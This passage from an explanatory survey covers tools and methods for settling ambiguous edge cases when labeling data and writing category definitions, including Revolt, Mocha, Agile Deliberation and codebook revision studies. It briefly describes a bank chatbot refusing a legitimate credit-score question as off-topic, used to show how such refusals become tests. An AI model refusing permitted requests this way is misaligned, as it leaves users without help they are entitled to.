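The comparison with no guidelines is much stronger evidence than the comparison with full guidelines. If each task were a coin toss between two methods, one of them would win all eight tasks less than 1% of the time and at least six about 29% of the time. Counting wins ignores how large they were, but on this count alone, Revolt did about as well as full guidelines and may have done better. Even matching full guidelines would be useful to a requester who doesn't yet know what the guidelines should be.

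Chang and colleagues also tried having workers explain their votes and then vote again, instead of sorting the items into categories, but this did not help. This was probably because the workers didn't know what the requester wanted and couldn't learn it from each other. For example, two workers could persuade a third that leopards are cats, but the requester might want only pet cats.

The experiment's main weakness is that no requester took part in the final step. Chang and colleagues simulated the requester's decisions from reference labels, the answers they treated as correct. The simulation did not account for a requester misunderstanding a category's name, hesitating over a mixed category or changing their mind. The results therefore show how good the labels can be if someone makes sound decisions about the groups. Real requesters would probably do somewhat worse, particularly if they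 were still working out what they wanted.

Revolt also depends on workers disagreeing about the ambiguous items. Suppose 80% of workers would call a cartoon cat a cat, and three workers vote on each picture. All three would say "cat" for about 51% of the cartoons, which would then get that label without any discussion. Nearly all the others would go into a category such as "cartoons". If the requester then decides that the items in that category aren't cats, the dataset will contain similar cartoons with opposite labels. To avoid this, the requester would also have to search the undisputed items, which aren't sorted into categories.

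Collecting votes, explanations and categories costs more than collecting votes alone. Chang and colleagues argue that requesters can recover the cost by reusing the categories, since they can change the boundary without collecting new data. If Revolt costs twice as much as a round of ordinary labeling, it breaks even the first time a requester would otherwise have had to pay for a second full round, and saves money after that. A requester who never changes the boundary gets only better labels for the extra money. A version of Revolt in which workers did not collaborate cost more and was less accurate.

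Chang and colleagues ran only small tests, the eight tasks and then a set of 300 newsgroup items, while the product team that Simard and colleagues describe sends out 50,000 examples at a time. With that many examples, workers are likely to invent different names for the same kind of case, and the requester might have to merge hundreds of categories before deciding anything.

### Putting items in order first

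Grouping suits edge cases that differ in kind, but when they differ in degree, people can postpone the decision by putting the items in order. The Cambridge notes describe this approach in Assess MS, a project that trained a program to assess multiple sclerosis from videos of patients. Neurologists labeled short clips for one or sometimes two full workdays. Their labels were noisy, partly because the categories divided a continuum, which made patients near a dividing line hard to place.

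The neurologists stopped labeling the videos directly and instead arranged a set of them in order on a touchscreen tool called SorTable. The program reconstructed the labels from the order. The algorithm's accuracy improved by 10%. People are better at judging which of two patients has worse movement than at grading each patient in isolation.

Ranking videos in sets is also more efficient than comparing them in pairs. A neurologist who puts eight videos in order has ranked all 28 pairs. If three look equally severe, the neurologist can stack them and treat them as one, which leaves six positions and 15 pairs to consider. SorTable also showed the videos on either side of the selected one, so people could check its position without remembering the whole set.

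An ordered set makes some later revisions easy. If the neurologists decide that "moderate" should begin at a milder level, they can move the dividing line without reordering the videos. The order is less useful if they add a criterion, because a ranking by tremor doesn't show which patients also have trouble with balance.

Assess MS also showed that the comparisons most useful to a program can be hard for people to make. The project tried choosing the videos that would be most informative for TrueSkill, a rating system designed to match players in online games. Close contests give TrueSkill the most information, so the neurologists had to compare videos that looked almost the same. People find very different videos easier to compare, and according to the notes, the strategy did not suit human labelers.

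### Revising a whole set of labels

In *DynamicLabels*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) extended crowd feedback to tasks with many categories. They note that researchers had studied Revolt only for yes-or-no labels. They also interviewed eight practitioners who had built label sets from scratch, some with 30 or more labels, and found that even those who had help from domain experts revised their labels several times.

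In DynamicLabels, a practitioner drafts a set of labels. Crowd workers first invent their own labels for some of the data, then label the same items with the practitioner's set. This order probably matters, since workers who had already seen the practitioner's labels might have trouble thinking of others.

The practitioner then sees how many items the labels cover and how many the workers disagree on. In the paper's example, the labels "forest", "building", "mountain", "sea" and "street" cover all 200 photographs of scenery, but workers disagree on 50 of them, most often over "building" and "street". The workers' own labels for such photographs include "city" and "urban", so the practitioner can preview the effect of replacing "building" and "street" with "city" before committing to the change.

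Practitioners can compare several candidate sets of labels. In the same illustration, one candidate covers 190 photographs with 20 conflicts, and another covers all 200 with 25. Which is better depends on the use, because the first leaves ten photographs unlabeled, which may be fine for a travel website but unacceptable for a navigation system. Merging labels reduces conflict partly by discarding distinctions, so a single label such as "outdoors" would produce almost no conflict but be nearly useless.

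Sixteen practitioners used both DynamicLabels and an ordinary crowd labeling system on scenery photographs and event fliers over two days. With DynamicLabels, they explored the feedback more flexibly, understood it better, and noticed conflicts and edge cases more easily. These benefits help with revising labels, but whether the final labels also make better classifiers depends on whether the practitioners kept the right distinctions.

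### What it costs to wait

Grouping usually takes longer than choosing between two buttons. *VisJSClassificator* (2019) is a tool that displays pictures in a graph so that people can label similar ones together. In a small test, one participant needed 64 minutes to label 475 pictures with it, compared with 49 minutes in a standard tool. The difference was larger for people who knew the tool and the pictures less well. Participants spent most of the extra time on clusters of one or two pictures, where they had to look closely to find a match.

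A tool that helps people stay consistent can slow them down even if it doesn't group items. *FARPLS* (2024) presents a tool for people who compare pairs of robot movements and say which they prefer. It shows extra information about each movement and suggests a break when someone's answers become inconsistent. People who used it were significantly more consistent than people who used a basic tool, but they took 39% longer on average (1,877 seconds compared with 1,350). Their time per pair fell more steeply as they went along, so the gap might narrow on a longer job.

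Small groups are a particular problem with edge cases because many are rare. Participants in the *VisJSClassificator* test were reluctant to create a label for only one or two pictures and preferred to mark them "other". This saves time at first, but "other" soon contains pictures that need different decisions, such as a tin of cat food, a paw-print scarf and a man in a lion costume.

The classifier also can't learn from undecided items. If the collector leaves every leopard and cartoon in "could be", the program can train only on the easy pictures, and its predictions about leopards will be guesses. Active learning makes this worse, because the program keeps selecting the items that the collector puts off. Waiting makes sense while the collector is still learning from new examples. After twenty leopards, another probably won't help, so the collector might as well decide.

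### When one decision hides real differences

A decision about a group is only as good as the group. People usually form groups by what the items have in common, before they know which differences will matter. Imagine that the collector has sorted 50 doubtful pictures into three groups and, if asked about each picture separately, would answer as follows:

| Group | Would accept | Would reject | Best single decision | Wrong labels |
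|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards | 2 | 18 | Reject | 2 |
| Cartoons | 11 | 9 | Accept | 9 |
| Cat food tins | 0 | 10 | Reject | 0 |

The collector makes three decisions instead of 50, but 11 of the 50 labels (22%) are wrong even with the best possible choice for each group. Most of the errors come from the cartoons, which include both house cats and cat-headed superheroes. If the collector splits that group in two and makes one more decision, only the two tame leopards (4%) are still mislabeled.

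Relabeling the groups a month later would not reveal the problem, because the collector would probably make the same decisions again. A mixed group can also cause classification errors. For example, a classifier trained on superheroes labeled as cats may label people in masks as cats too.

The collector can check a group before deciding by judging a few of its pictures individually. Random samples usually reveal when a group is evenly mixed. Three cartoons drawn at random would all get the same answer about 22% of the time, and five only about 4% of the time. Random samples are much more likely to miss rare exceptions. Five random leopards would include neither of the tame ones about 55% of the time, so the collector would do better to look at the pictures that least resemble the rest of the group.

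## How do tools find the cases that make people reconsider?

The collector can decide about leopards as a group only after seeing some. If 300 pictures in a million are doubtful, someone labeling at random will see a doubtful one about every 3,300 pictures. Active learning is the usual shortcut, but it finds pictures that are hard for the program to classify, and many of those are easy for the person.

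### What models and people find hard

Someone collecting pictures for a category has to decide what each picture shows and whether that belongs in the category. A classifier can be nearly certain that a picture shows a leopard, but the collector decides whether leopards belong. If the collector accepted three leopards early on, the classifier may keep accepting leopards with high confidence long after the collector has begun to doubt that they belong.

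*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) is one of several studies that measure how closely models' uncertainty matches people's. It compared the uncertainty of eight trained image classifiers with disagreement among people. About 50 people labeled each of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, and up to ten people named the emotion in each of 3,572 pictures of faces. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.24 to 0.35 for the animals and vehicles and 0.41 to 0.55 for the faces, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pictures identically. Disagreement among the models matched human disagreement little better.

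For 50.4% of the animal and vehicle pictures, all eight models agreed while people's labels differed. The reverse happened for only 2.6%. For faces, the figures were 33.5% and 5.2%. The 50.4% probably exaggerates the problem, because one stray vote among 50 people counted as disagreement. If each person pressed the wrong key 1% of the time, about 40% of clear pictures would have at least one stray vote. The correlations are better evidence because they account for how much people disagreed, although stray votes can weaken them too.

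Part of the gap between human and model uncertainty comes from ordinary training, which gives each picture one label and so doesn't show the classifier which pictures people disagree about. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, found correlations between the two of at most 0.35 on three image collections, and almost zero on one. When they trained classifiers on the full spread of people's answers, the correlations rose on all three, to as much as 0.47.

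Language models show a similar gap. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four language models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments. The models' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at only 0.20 to 0.24. A smaller model trained on labeled comments of the same kind reached 0.47.

A model's confidence still gives some indication of where people disagree. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of educational assessment, three small language models all reported lower confidence when human scorers had split. Claude Haiku averaged 0.91 on unanimous decisions and 0.83 on split ones, a gap of 1.16 standard deviations. If its confidence scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen split decision would get a lower score than a randomly chosen unanimous one about 79% of the time. The gap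 was smallest for Gemini Lite, which almost always reported at least 98% confidence.

Disagreement between people is also an imperfect guide to one person's doubts. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge whether a statement followed from a photograph's caption, and later whether it followed from the photograph itself. Their confidence, rated from 1 to 6, averaged about 5.4 when all five agreed and about 4.7 when they split three to two, so people often felt fairly sure even when they disagreed. A tool meant to make one person reconsider therefore has to look for gaps in that person's definition.

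### Mocha: changing one detail at a time

Mocha, the labeling tool that generates variants of an item, looks for these gaps by turning the user's labels into readable rules. When sorting restaurant reviews, for example, a user might label "Breakfast was delicious" as a comment on the product. After every ten labels, Mocha searches for word patterns that fit the user's labels so far. It might produce the rule that any sentence containing "delicious", "good" or a close synonym is about the product.

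A language model (GPT-4o in the study) then generates phrases that match this rule but belong under a different label, such as "good but overpriced" for the label "price". It inserts one of them into the original sentence and changes as little else as possible, which could produce "Breakfast was good but overpriced". Mocha keeps the new sentence only if it still matches the rule and the language model gives it the other label. The rule and the language model therefore give different labels to every sentence the user sees. The user decides which label is right, and can choose both.

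Mocha shows the words that stayed the same in gray and the new ones in black. It also colors the words that matched the rule, so the user can see why the classifier would get the sentence wrong.

*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* bases this design on two psychological theories. According to Variation Theory, people learn which features matter by seeing one change while the others stay the same. Students who see triangles in different orientations, for example, can work out that orientation doesn't matter. Structural Alignment Theory holds that people compare things by matching up their parts, which is why Mocha highlights the words that differ. In the paper's example, someone defines a sandwich as two slices of bread with meat in between, and a good question to ask them is whether grilled cheese is a sandwich.

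Mocha generates its own examples, so it can show users cases that raise questions their own collection would not. But users may spend time deciding how to label sentences that no customer would ever write.

The researchers tested Mocha on 18 people and presented the results at a conference in 2025. Nine participants sorted Yelp reviews by whether they concerned price, service, environment or products, and nine sorted passages from tales by emotion. All were free to interpret the labels in their own way. Each person spent 25 minutes with each of three versions of the tool. One version generated examples without using the rules, another used the rules, and the third also highlighted the differences.

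People labeled about 85 items with the highlighted version and about 70 with each of the other two. The first example in a batch took about as long to label in every version, but people finished the batch significantly faster with highlighting (p < 0.0001). Using the rules without highlighting saved no time. Participants also felt they learned more about the data with highlighting, but the three versions did not differ significantly in mental workload.

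The researchers measured the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of items given a label that should have it) with recall (the share of items that should have the label that get it). Adding the generated examples to the training data raised F1 for 16 of the 18 participants, and the average rose from 0.52 to 0.72. The other two participants had started with the highest scores, and theirs fell from 0.68 to 0.67 and from 0.92 to 0.78.

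Some participants changed what their labels meant as they worked. One had labeled a sentence as being about service but, after seeing its variants, decided it was also about a product, because service is what a business such as a doctor's office sells. Another first focused on one part of a sentence, noticed a different part when the variants changed it, and then redefined "service" to include comments about staff.

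Other participants used their first answer as an anchor. One labeled a generated sentence both "sad" and "fearful" because the original had made her imagine a frightening story. She said she would probably have chosen only "sad" without it. The highlighting that helps people notice a difference can therefore also lead them to carry over an interpretation from the previous sentence. Participants did not relabel the same sentences later, so the study can't show which of these changes lasted.

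The F1 comparison has a simpler problem, which is that one classifier had more training data than the other. The first trained on the real sentences a participant had labeled, and the second trained on those plus the generated ones. More data usually helps, wherever it comes from. In one case, a participant had labeled too few real sentences about service for Mocha to find any rule, and the generated sentences supplied the missing examples. A fairer test would give the first classifier as many extra real sentences as the second got generated ones. The F1 results also don't compare the three versions of the tool, so they can't show whether examples based on the rules helped the classifier more than other generated examples did.

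### Agile Deliberation: searching for gaps in a definition

Wang and colleagues designed Agile Deliberation, released in December 2025, around how professional content moderators work. They analyzed 20 definitions that moderators had written, along with the discussions behind them, then held one-hour sessions in which five moderators each defined a new concept and discussed the difficulties.

The moderators usually began by breaking a concept into parts and listing kinds of images that did or didn't belong. They found this step fairly easy. Next they looked for borderline images to test the definition. For example, one definition of "beautiful images" included city parks and excluded factories, but then the moderators came across an industrial site converted into a park.

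Finding images like that one was slow and often frustrating. Searches for similar images returned lookalikes that were not borderline. The moderators also tried search terms from language models, but these tended to leave out the cropping, blur and clutter that make real images hard to classify.

Agile Deliberation follows the same two stages. In the first, scoping, the user enters a concept and a short description. A language model proposes sub-concepts with sample images, and the user includes, excludes or discards each one. One definition of "healthy food" in the paper included prepared dishes, such as salads and grain bowls, and drinks, such as smoothies and fresh juice. It excluded processed food (including pizza, mayonnaise and whipped cream), raw ingredients, and scenes where food is not the main subject.

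This definition also works as the classifier, because a model that interprets images applies it to each picture. A picture belongs if it fits at least one included sub-concept and no excluded one. Taken literally, this rule excludes a salad with even a spoonful of mayonnaise.

In the second stage, the system searches for images that expose such problems. A language model reads the definition and writes queries for doubtful cases, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing. Each query retrieves 50 to 100 images, which the system clusters by appearance. The system then favors clusters where the user has often corrected the classifier or written comments, and gives some weight to clusters the user has barely seen.

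The system then samples 25 images from one cluster. For each image, a model is told to assume that the user disagrees with the classifier's label and to identify an ambiguity in the definition that could explain why. If there is no plausible ambiguity, the image is probably a clear case. The system groups the explanations by meaning and selects about five images that involve the same ambiguity. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method can select images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

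The user reads the classifier's prediction and explanation for each image and then gives a label. If the two disagree, the user adds a short comment, such as "too much cream in this salad; a light drizzle can be in-scope". Several rounds might go like this:

| Round | Doubtful images | User's decision | Change to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salads with creamy dressing | A light drizzle is fine, but a thick layer is not | Only large amounts of mayonnaise or cream rule out a dish |
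| 2 | Sweet fruit juice | Juice counts if it looks freshly squeezed, but not if it is in a carton | "Processed food" now includes packaged juice |
| 3 | Dishes in preparation | A salad counts once someone has mixed it | "Raw ingredients" no longer covers food that is nearly ready |

(The kinds of image come from Wang and colleagues' examples, but the decisions in the second and third rounds are invented.)

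After each round, a language model writes five candidate definitions that incorporate the user's comments in different ways. The system keeps the three that perform best on the new images. From those, it chooses the one with the highest F1 on all the labels the user has given so far:

dₜ₊₁ = argmax F1(f_d, Lₜ)

Here dₜ₊₁ is the next definition, f_d is the classifier that uses candidate definition d, and Lₜ is the set of all labels up to round t. The user can edit the chosen definition before the next round.

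### The 18 sessions

Wang and colleagues recruited nine people within their organization who had never worked as content moderators. Each did two sessions of about 90 minutes, one with Agile Deliberation and one with a manual method. In the manual sessions, people searched for borderline images themselves and rewrote the definition in response. They could also consult detailed definitions from Modeling Collaborator, an earlier system that expands a concept automatically.

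The two concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", a category of clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes of work on a definition, each participant labeled 200 new images as a test. The "zero-shot" classifier in these results used only the short description of the concept:

| Concept and method | F1, zero-shot | F1, Modeling Collaborator | F1, participant's definition | Gain over zero-shot |
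|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

Agile Deliberation's F1 score averaged 0.105 higher than the zero-shot score and 0.07 higher than Modeling Collaborator's. The comparison with the automated methods is fairly convincing because all three classifiers were tested against the same people's labels. An automated system can expand a definition, but it cannot learn, for example, that a particular user tolerates a drizzle of cream.

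The comparison with the manual method is much weaker. Each person worked on a different concept in each session, so for any one concept, different people used each method. Wang and colleagues had a good reason for this design, since someone who had already defined healthy food would begin the second session with a clear boundary, which would bias the result. But it left only four or five people, on average, for each combination of method and concept.

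For "healthy food", the two groups weren't comparable from the start. The zero-shot classifier scored 0.82 against the manual group's labels, which left little room to improve, but only 0.48 against the other group's. For "paid to play", the groups were closer, and their gains differed by 0.03. Individual scores varied enough that that difference could easily be chance.

The small advantage also disappeared with other models. When Wang and colleagues gave the finished paid-to-play definitions to two Qwen models, the manual definitions improved more over zero-shot than the Agile Deliberation ones did (0.15 compared with 0.06 on the smaller model, and 0.12 compared with 0.10 on the larger). The Agile Deliberation definitions still had higher final scores (0.52 compared with 0.51, and 0.59 compared with 0.50), but the two sets of definitions were scored against different people's labels.

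Participants' behavior in the sessions is better evidence that the tool finds useful cases. In the manual condition, participants tried an average of 7.3 searches and often stuck to one kind of ambiguity. One kept searching for healthy food next to fried food. Another found it hard to think of searches that would contradict their definition, because they didn't always know where its boundary was. People using Agile Deliberation considered more varied questions, including how to treat meals high in carbohydrates and dishes still being prepared.

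All nine participants preferred Agile Deliberation, and they rated it significantly less effortful and less stressful. But they found it about equally easy to create a comprehensive definition with either method (ratings of 4.11 and 4.00). The study tested the system only as a whole, so the benefit may have come from the borderline images, from the language model's rewriting, or from both.

### Whose concept is the classifier learning?

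Both studies scored classifiers against labels that people had finalized after using the tool. This is a reasonable way to test whether a classifier fits what the user wants now, but a high score can mean either that the classifier learned the user's concept or that the user adopted the classifier's. For example, if someone gives up on an exception for light dressing because the classifier keeps getting it wrong, the classifier's F1 will also rise.

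Both tools could easily influence users' labels. Mocha suggests a label for each generated sentence, and the user accepts or rejects that label. Agile Deliberation shows a prediction and an explanation before the user decides. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 appeared far more accurate when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions than against labels from people who had not.

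Influence from the tool might also explain part of the gap between the two groups that worked on the healthy food concept. The people who used Agile Deliberation accepted about a third of the test images that the zero-shot classifier accepted, while the manual group accepted nearly three-quarters. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how complicated the participants' concepts were, which is quite possible with so few people. But 45 minutes of studying doubtful dishes could also have made the first group stricter, and nobody had labeled the test images beforehand, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

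The same problem affects the improvement from round to round. Wang and colleagues report that F1 fluctuated but tended to rise, and suggest that longer sessions might raise it further. They measured every round's definition against labels from the end of the session. If a user's concept changed during the session, the early definitions would score lower even if each had matched the concept perfectly at the time.

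A stronger test would have people label the same images before the session, right after it and a month later. A comparison group could spend the 45 minutes looking at random images. New labels that lasted the month would suggest refinement.

### How old labels can outvote new ones

Agile Deliberation can show people a case that changes their mind and then fail to update its definition to match. It chooses definitions by their F1 on all labels so far, so a user's earlier labels can outweigh the new one. The problem was different in the bisection example, where the email program never showed the user the question that would have revealed their new cutoff.

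Suppose a user has labeled 40 images and accepted 20 of them as healthy food, including eight creamy salads. The next batch is five more creamy salads, and the user rejects them all, having decided that creamy salads are not healthy. Two candidate definitions match all the labels for other foods, but one accepts creamy salads and the other excludes them.

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of images the classifier rightly accepts, FP the number it wrongly accepts, and FN the number it wrongly rejects. The old-style definition rightly accepts 20 images and wrongly accepts five, so its F1 is 40/45, or 0.89. The new one rightly accepts 12 but wrongly rejects the eight creamy salads that the user accepted earlier, so its F1 is 24/32, or 0.75. The system therefore ranks the definition that the user has just abandoned above the new one.

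The user would have to reject 14 creamy salads before the new definition scored higher than the old one, although only eight old labels contradict it. If the system counted errors instead, nine would be enough. F1 makes narrowing a concept especially hard because each outdated acceptance counts against the new definition as a missed image and also reduces its number of correct acceptances. Widening is easier. If the user had first rejected the eight creamy salads, with 20 other images accepted, and then started accepting creamy salads, seven new acceptances would be enough.

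The first stage of selection offers some protection, because if at least three of the five candidates exclude creamy salads, only those will reach the final comparison and the change will go through. This may happen often, since the language model writes the candidates in response to the user's comments. But if only one or two candidates reflect the change, a candidate that keeps the old rule will reach the final comparison and can win. A candidate could also fit both the old and new labels by relying on a coincidence, for example if all the salads the user accepted earlier happened to contain tomatoes.

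Using all the labels stops one careless batch from undoing a definition that has worked for many rounds. Unlike the formula, the user can tell whether the new labels were careless or considered, so the system could show the eight earlier salads next to the new ones and ask whether the old labels still apply. Mocha's layout already encourages a similar review by placing each variant below the original sentence, and three participants went back and added labels to originals after seeing the variants.

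## How are written definitions revised and tested as new cases appear?

People who label on someone else's behalf need a written definition, and their questions often improve it. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, describe this process in political science before language models did much of the labeling. A researcher who wanted to count protests in news reports would hire annotators, who would soon ask whether labor strikes counted or how many people had to be present. The researcher then had to settle these edge cases in writing.

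A language model given only the word "protest" will usually return a label for every report and no questions about what counts as a protest. Most of the labels will look plausible. Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure". One of their examples is their own 2021 study, in which they used a model to find reports of police failing to "intervene" but gave it no definition of intervention.

Researchers define protests differently. The conflict dataset ACLED requires at least three participants and excludes labor strikes and violence by protesters. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which counts protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent protests. A report of young people smashing shop windows could therefore count as a protest for the Consortium but not for ACLED. Neither definition is more accurate, since they serve different purposes.

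Halterman and Keith also simulated a study in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome such as the opposition's vote share, and violent ones sharply lowered it. If the definition didn't specify whether violent events counted, the estimated effect was wrong on average. Neither more accurate model labels nor a statistical correction based on 1,000 expert labels fixed this, because the experts had followed the same incomplete definition.

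One proposed test of whether a written definition is complete is that two experts, working separately from the text alone, should agree almost perfectly. A published codebook on how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions falls well short of that standard. Tai and Li (2026) note in *When F1 Is Not Enough* that the codebook's original team reached an agreement of 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha) after several rounds of training, while outsiders who had only the text reached about 0.43. The team had probably settled some cases in conversation without writing the answers down.

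### One definition, two edge cases

People usually revise a definition by labeling some cases, looking for conflicts, editing the text, and applying the new version to both old and new cases. Suppose a researcher has labeled 200 news reports using this definition: "A protest is a public gathering of three or more people to express a political grievance."

The next report describes nurses picketing outside a hospital over their pay. Two annotators disagree about whether pay is a political grievance. The researcher decides that the picket counts and adds "or a grievance against an employer" to the definition. A later report describes a march where participants smashed shop windows. The researcher excludes such events by adding "without violence by the participants".

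| Edit | Labels the edit can't change | Old labels to check | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 60 yes, 140 no |
| Add grievances against an employer | All 60 yeses | The noes, starting with 12 that mention a workplace dispute | 7 become yes: 67 yes, 133 no |
| Exclude violence by participants | All 133 noes | The yeses, starting with 9 that mention violence | 4 become no: 63 yes, 137 no |

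As with the changes to the bank's policy, each edit can change labels in only one direction, the first from no to yes and the second from yes to no. The second check has to include the seven reports that the first edit added, because one of them might describe strikers who burned a truck, and its label would change back to no. Five of the nine reports that mention violence keep their label because they describe police attacking peaceful marchers.

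A search for "strike" would miss a report that uses the word "walkout", so the researcher should also read a random sample of the other reports labeled "no". The check also depends on the old labels having followed the old definition. If one annotator had been rejecting every gathering of fewer than 20 people, neither the search nor the sample would be designed to find those mistakes.

If a language model does the labeling, it should label all 200 reports again after each edit, because new wording can affect its answers in unexpected ways. The second edit gives no reason to change a no to a yes, so if the model makes that change, either the old label or the new one is wrong.

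### Deciding whether the definition is at fault

A conflict between a model's label and a person's doesn't always call for an edit. Tai and Li look for the most common kinds of conflict, read five to ten examples of each, and sort them by cause:

- If the definition clearly supports the person's label, the model made a mistake.
- If it clearly supports the model's label, or if people labeled similar documents differently, the problem is in the existing labels.
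- If the definition is vague or contradicts itself, but its intended meaning is clear enough, someone should fix the wording.
- If nothing in the definition settles the case, someone has to make a new decision about the concept.

Tai and Li edit the text only for the third cause and leave new decisions to subject experts. The researcher's decision about the nurses would probably be a new one, since "political grievance" could reasonably include or exclude a pay dispute.

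Tai and Li revised a codebook that sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. The definition of "Assassination" required a deliberate target, but a note below it extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds. They changed the note to require some indication in the report that someone had singled out the victim. "Other" had covered whatever didn't fit elsewhere, so they listed the conditions under which it applied.

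The model's F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on 1,045 reports not used in the edits, and its F1 for "Riot" rose from 0.73 to 0.77, although nobody had edited that entry. Tai and Li left another weak category, government attacks on civilians, unchanged. Its existing labels were inconsistent, with nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses placed in different categories.

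An edit to a definition can also help one model and hurt another. In the codebook on claiming credit, a clarification based on errors by Google's Gemma raised Gemma's F1 score for the edited category by 0.044 but lowered the score of Meta's Llama by 0.029. Anyone who switches models should therefore test the definition again, even if its text stays the same.

### Growing the tests along with the definition

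Developers often change a model's instructions, glance at a few outputs and move on. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a system that turns each problem a user finds into a permanent test. One of their examples is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions:

1. A language model writes questions that the current instructions may not settle, such as how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses to answer because it takes this to be a question about employment.
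2. The user marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason, for example that the bot should always answer questions about credit scores.
3. The system writes three similar questions, and the user labels the chatbot's answers to see whether the reason applies to them too.
4. The system suggests a change to the instructions, which the user can accept, edit or reject.
5. The new questions join the test set, and the chatbot answers every question in the set again. The user sees the old and new answers side by side.

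Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea, each wrote rules for moderating comments, once with this system and once with a plain editor. They had up to ten minutes each time, and then labeled 20 real comments as acceptable or not. The model's F1 against those labels averaged 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the plain editor (p = 0.02). Test sets averaged 14.2 items with the full system and 7.9 with the plain editor. Nine people put concrete examples in their instructions with the full system, compared with two with the plain editor.

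The plain editor lacked both the generated cases and the suggested edits, so the study can't show which of them helped. As with Mocha and Agile Deliberation, the tool may also have influenced the labels participants gave afterwards.

A growing test set needs updating when the user's concept changes. In Lee and Kahng's system, an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's output) gives a first verdict on each new answer, using the user's earlier labels as examples. If the user has changed their mind since labeling them, the judge learns the old standard from some of those examples. The user can overrule any verdict but has to notice the problem first.

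*Goldsmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses old cases more strictly. A language model proposes changes to a definition, and the system accepts a change only if it reduces errors on 15 examples labeled by experts. This blocks careless edits, but as in Agile Deliberation, outdated labels can also block a deliberate change of concept. The researcher should therefore update the label of any picket among the 15 examples before testing a definition that includes strikes.

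### Revising without labels

Many people skip the tests and keep editing a prompt until the results look right. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to do this with GPT-4o, now several generations old. Participants wrote instructions for rating the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale, looked at the model's labels, and revised the instructions at least four times. At the end, they labeled 50 tweets themselves, and the researchers tested each version of the prompt against those labels.

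After four revisions, accuracy had improved for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one, which is roughly what would happen if revisions were as likely to hurt as to help. The average rose from 54.2% to 55.3%, or about half a tweet out of 50. The test even favored the later prompts, because the labels came from the end of the session, as they did with Agile Deliberation.

Six of the ten people who saw 50 tweets per round improved, compared with three of the ten who saw 10 tweets. This fits the idea that people need to see many cases to find the gaps in their instructions, but the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

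Reading the model's explanations didn't seem to help. Two of the eight people who saw them improved, compared with seven of the 12 who did not see them. Those who saw explanations also agreed more with each other in their final labels (an average kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.19). He and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to adopt the model's judgments instead of teaching it their own. These groups were also small, and the 12 included two people who had turned the explanations off.

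People could tell which of two prompts is better by labeling even a few examples themselves. Someone who labels 20 tweets before writing any instructions can check each revision against those labels, and can change the labels if they change their mind after seeing more tweets.

### Sending experts to disputed cases

Experts have little time for labeling, so it helps to know which cases need them. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases on which several language models disagree, since disagreement may indicate a gap in the definition. For researchers, these disagreements partly replace the questions that annotators used to ask.

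The project classified what tutors say in online mathematics lessons, using 29 labels such as different ways of helping a student, plus "none". Two education experts wrote a first codebook and then spent six months labeling, discussing and revising it. For the experiment, the researchers went back to the first version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement about each utterance by its normalized entropy:

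D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ 6

Here p is the share of the six models that chose a given label, and the sum covers all the labels chosen. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. An even split between two labels gives 0.39, and a split of three, two and one gives 0.56.

The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts' time. The experts edited revisions that a language model had proposed, answered the model's questions about recurring disagreements, or labeled disputed utterances and gave their reasons. In the last method, each expert labeled 60 utterances without seeing the models' answers, and a language model used the labels and reasons to revise the codebook. The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 utterances that the experts had labeled during the original project:

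| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First version | | 53.4% |
| Revised by AI alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited AI revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labeled cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | Six months of work | 57.8% |

(The ranges cover different ways of turning the experts' input into a codebook.)

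Editing the AI's revisions barely helped, probably because the revisions relied on the model's guesses about which side of each boundary the experts wanted, and the experts may not have noticed every wrong guess. When the experts labeled a case and explained it, they stated directly which side they wanted.

The experts had already finished the six-month project when they gave their three hours of input, and they drew on what they had learned from it, so the table doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. They also used the three methods in the same order, with labeling last, when they had the most practice. A language model wrote the best codebook for other models to use, but the experts' version may work better for people.

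When the codebook changed, the experts didn't revisit the test labels they had already agreed on. Some of those labels may therefore follow rules the experts later dropped, and a codebook with the newer rules would score worse on those cases.

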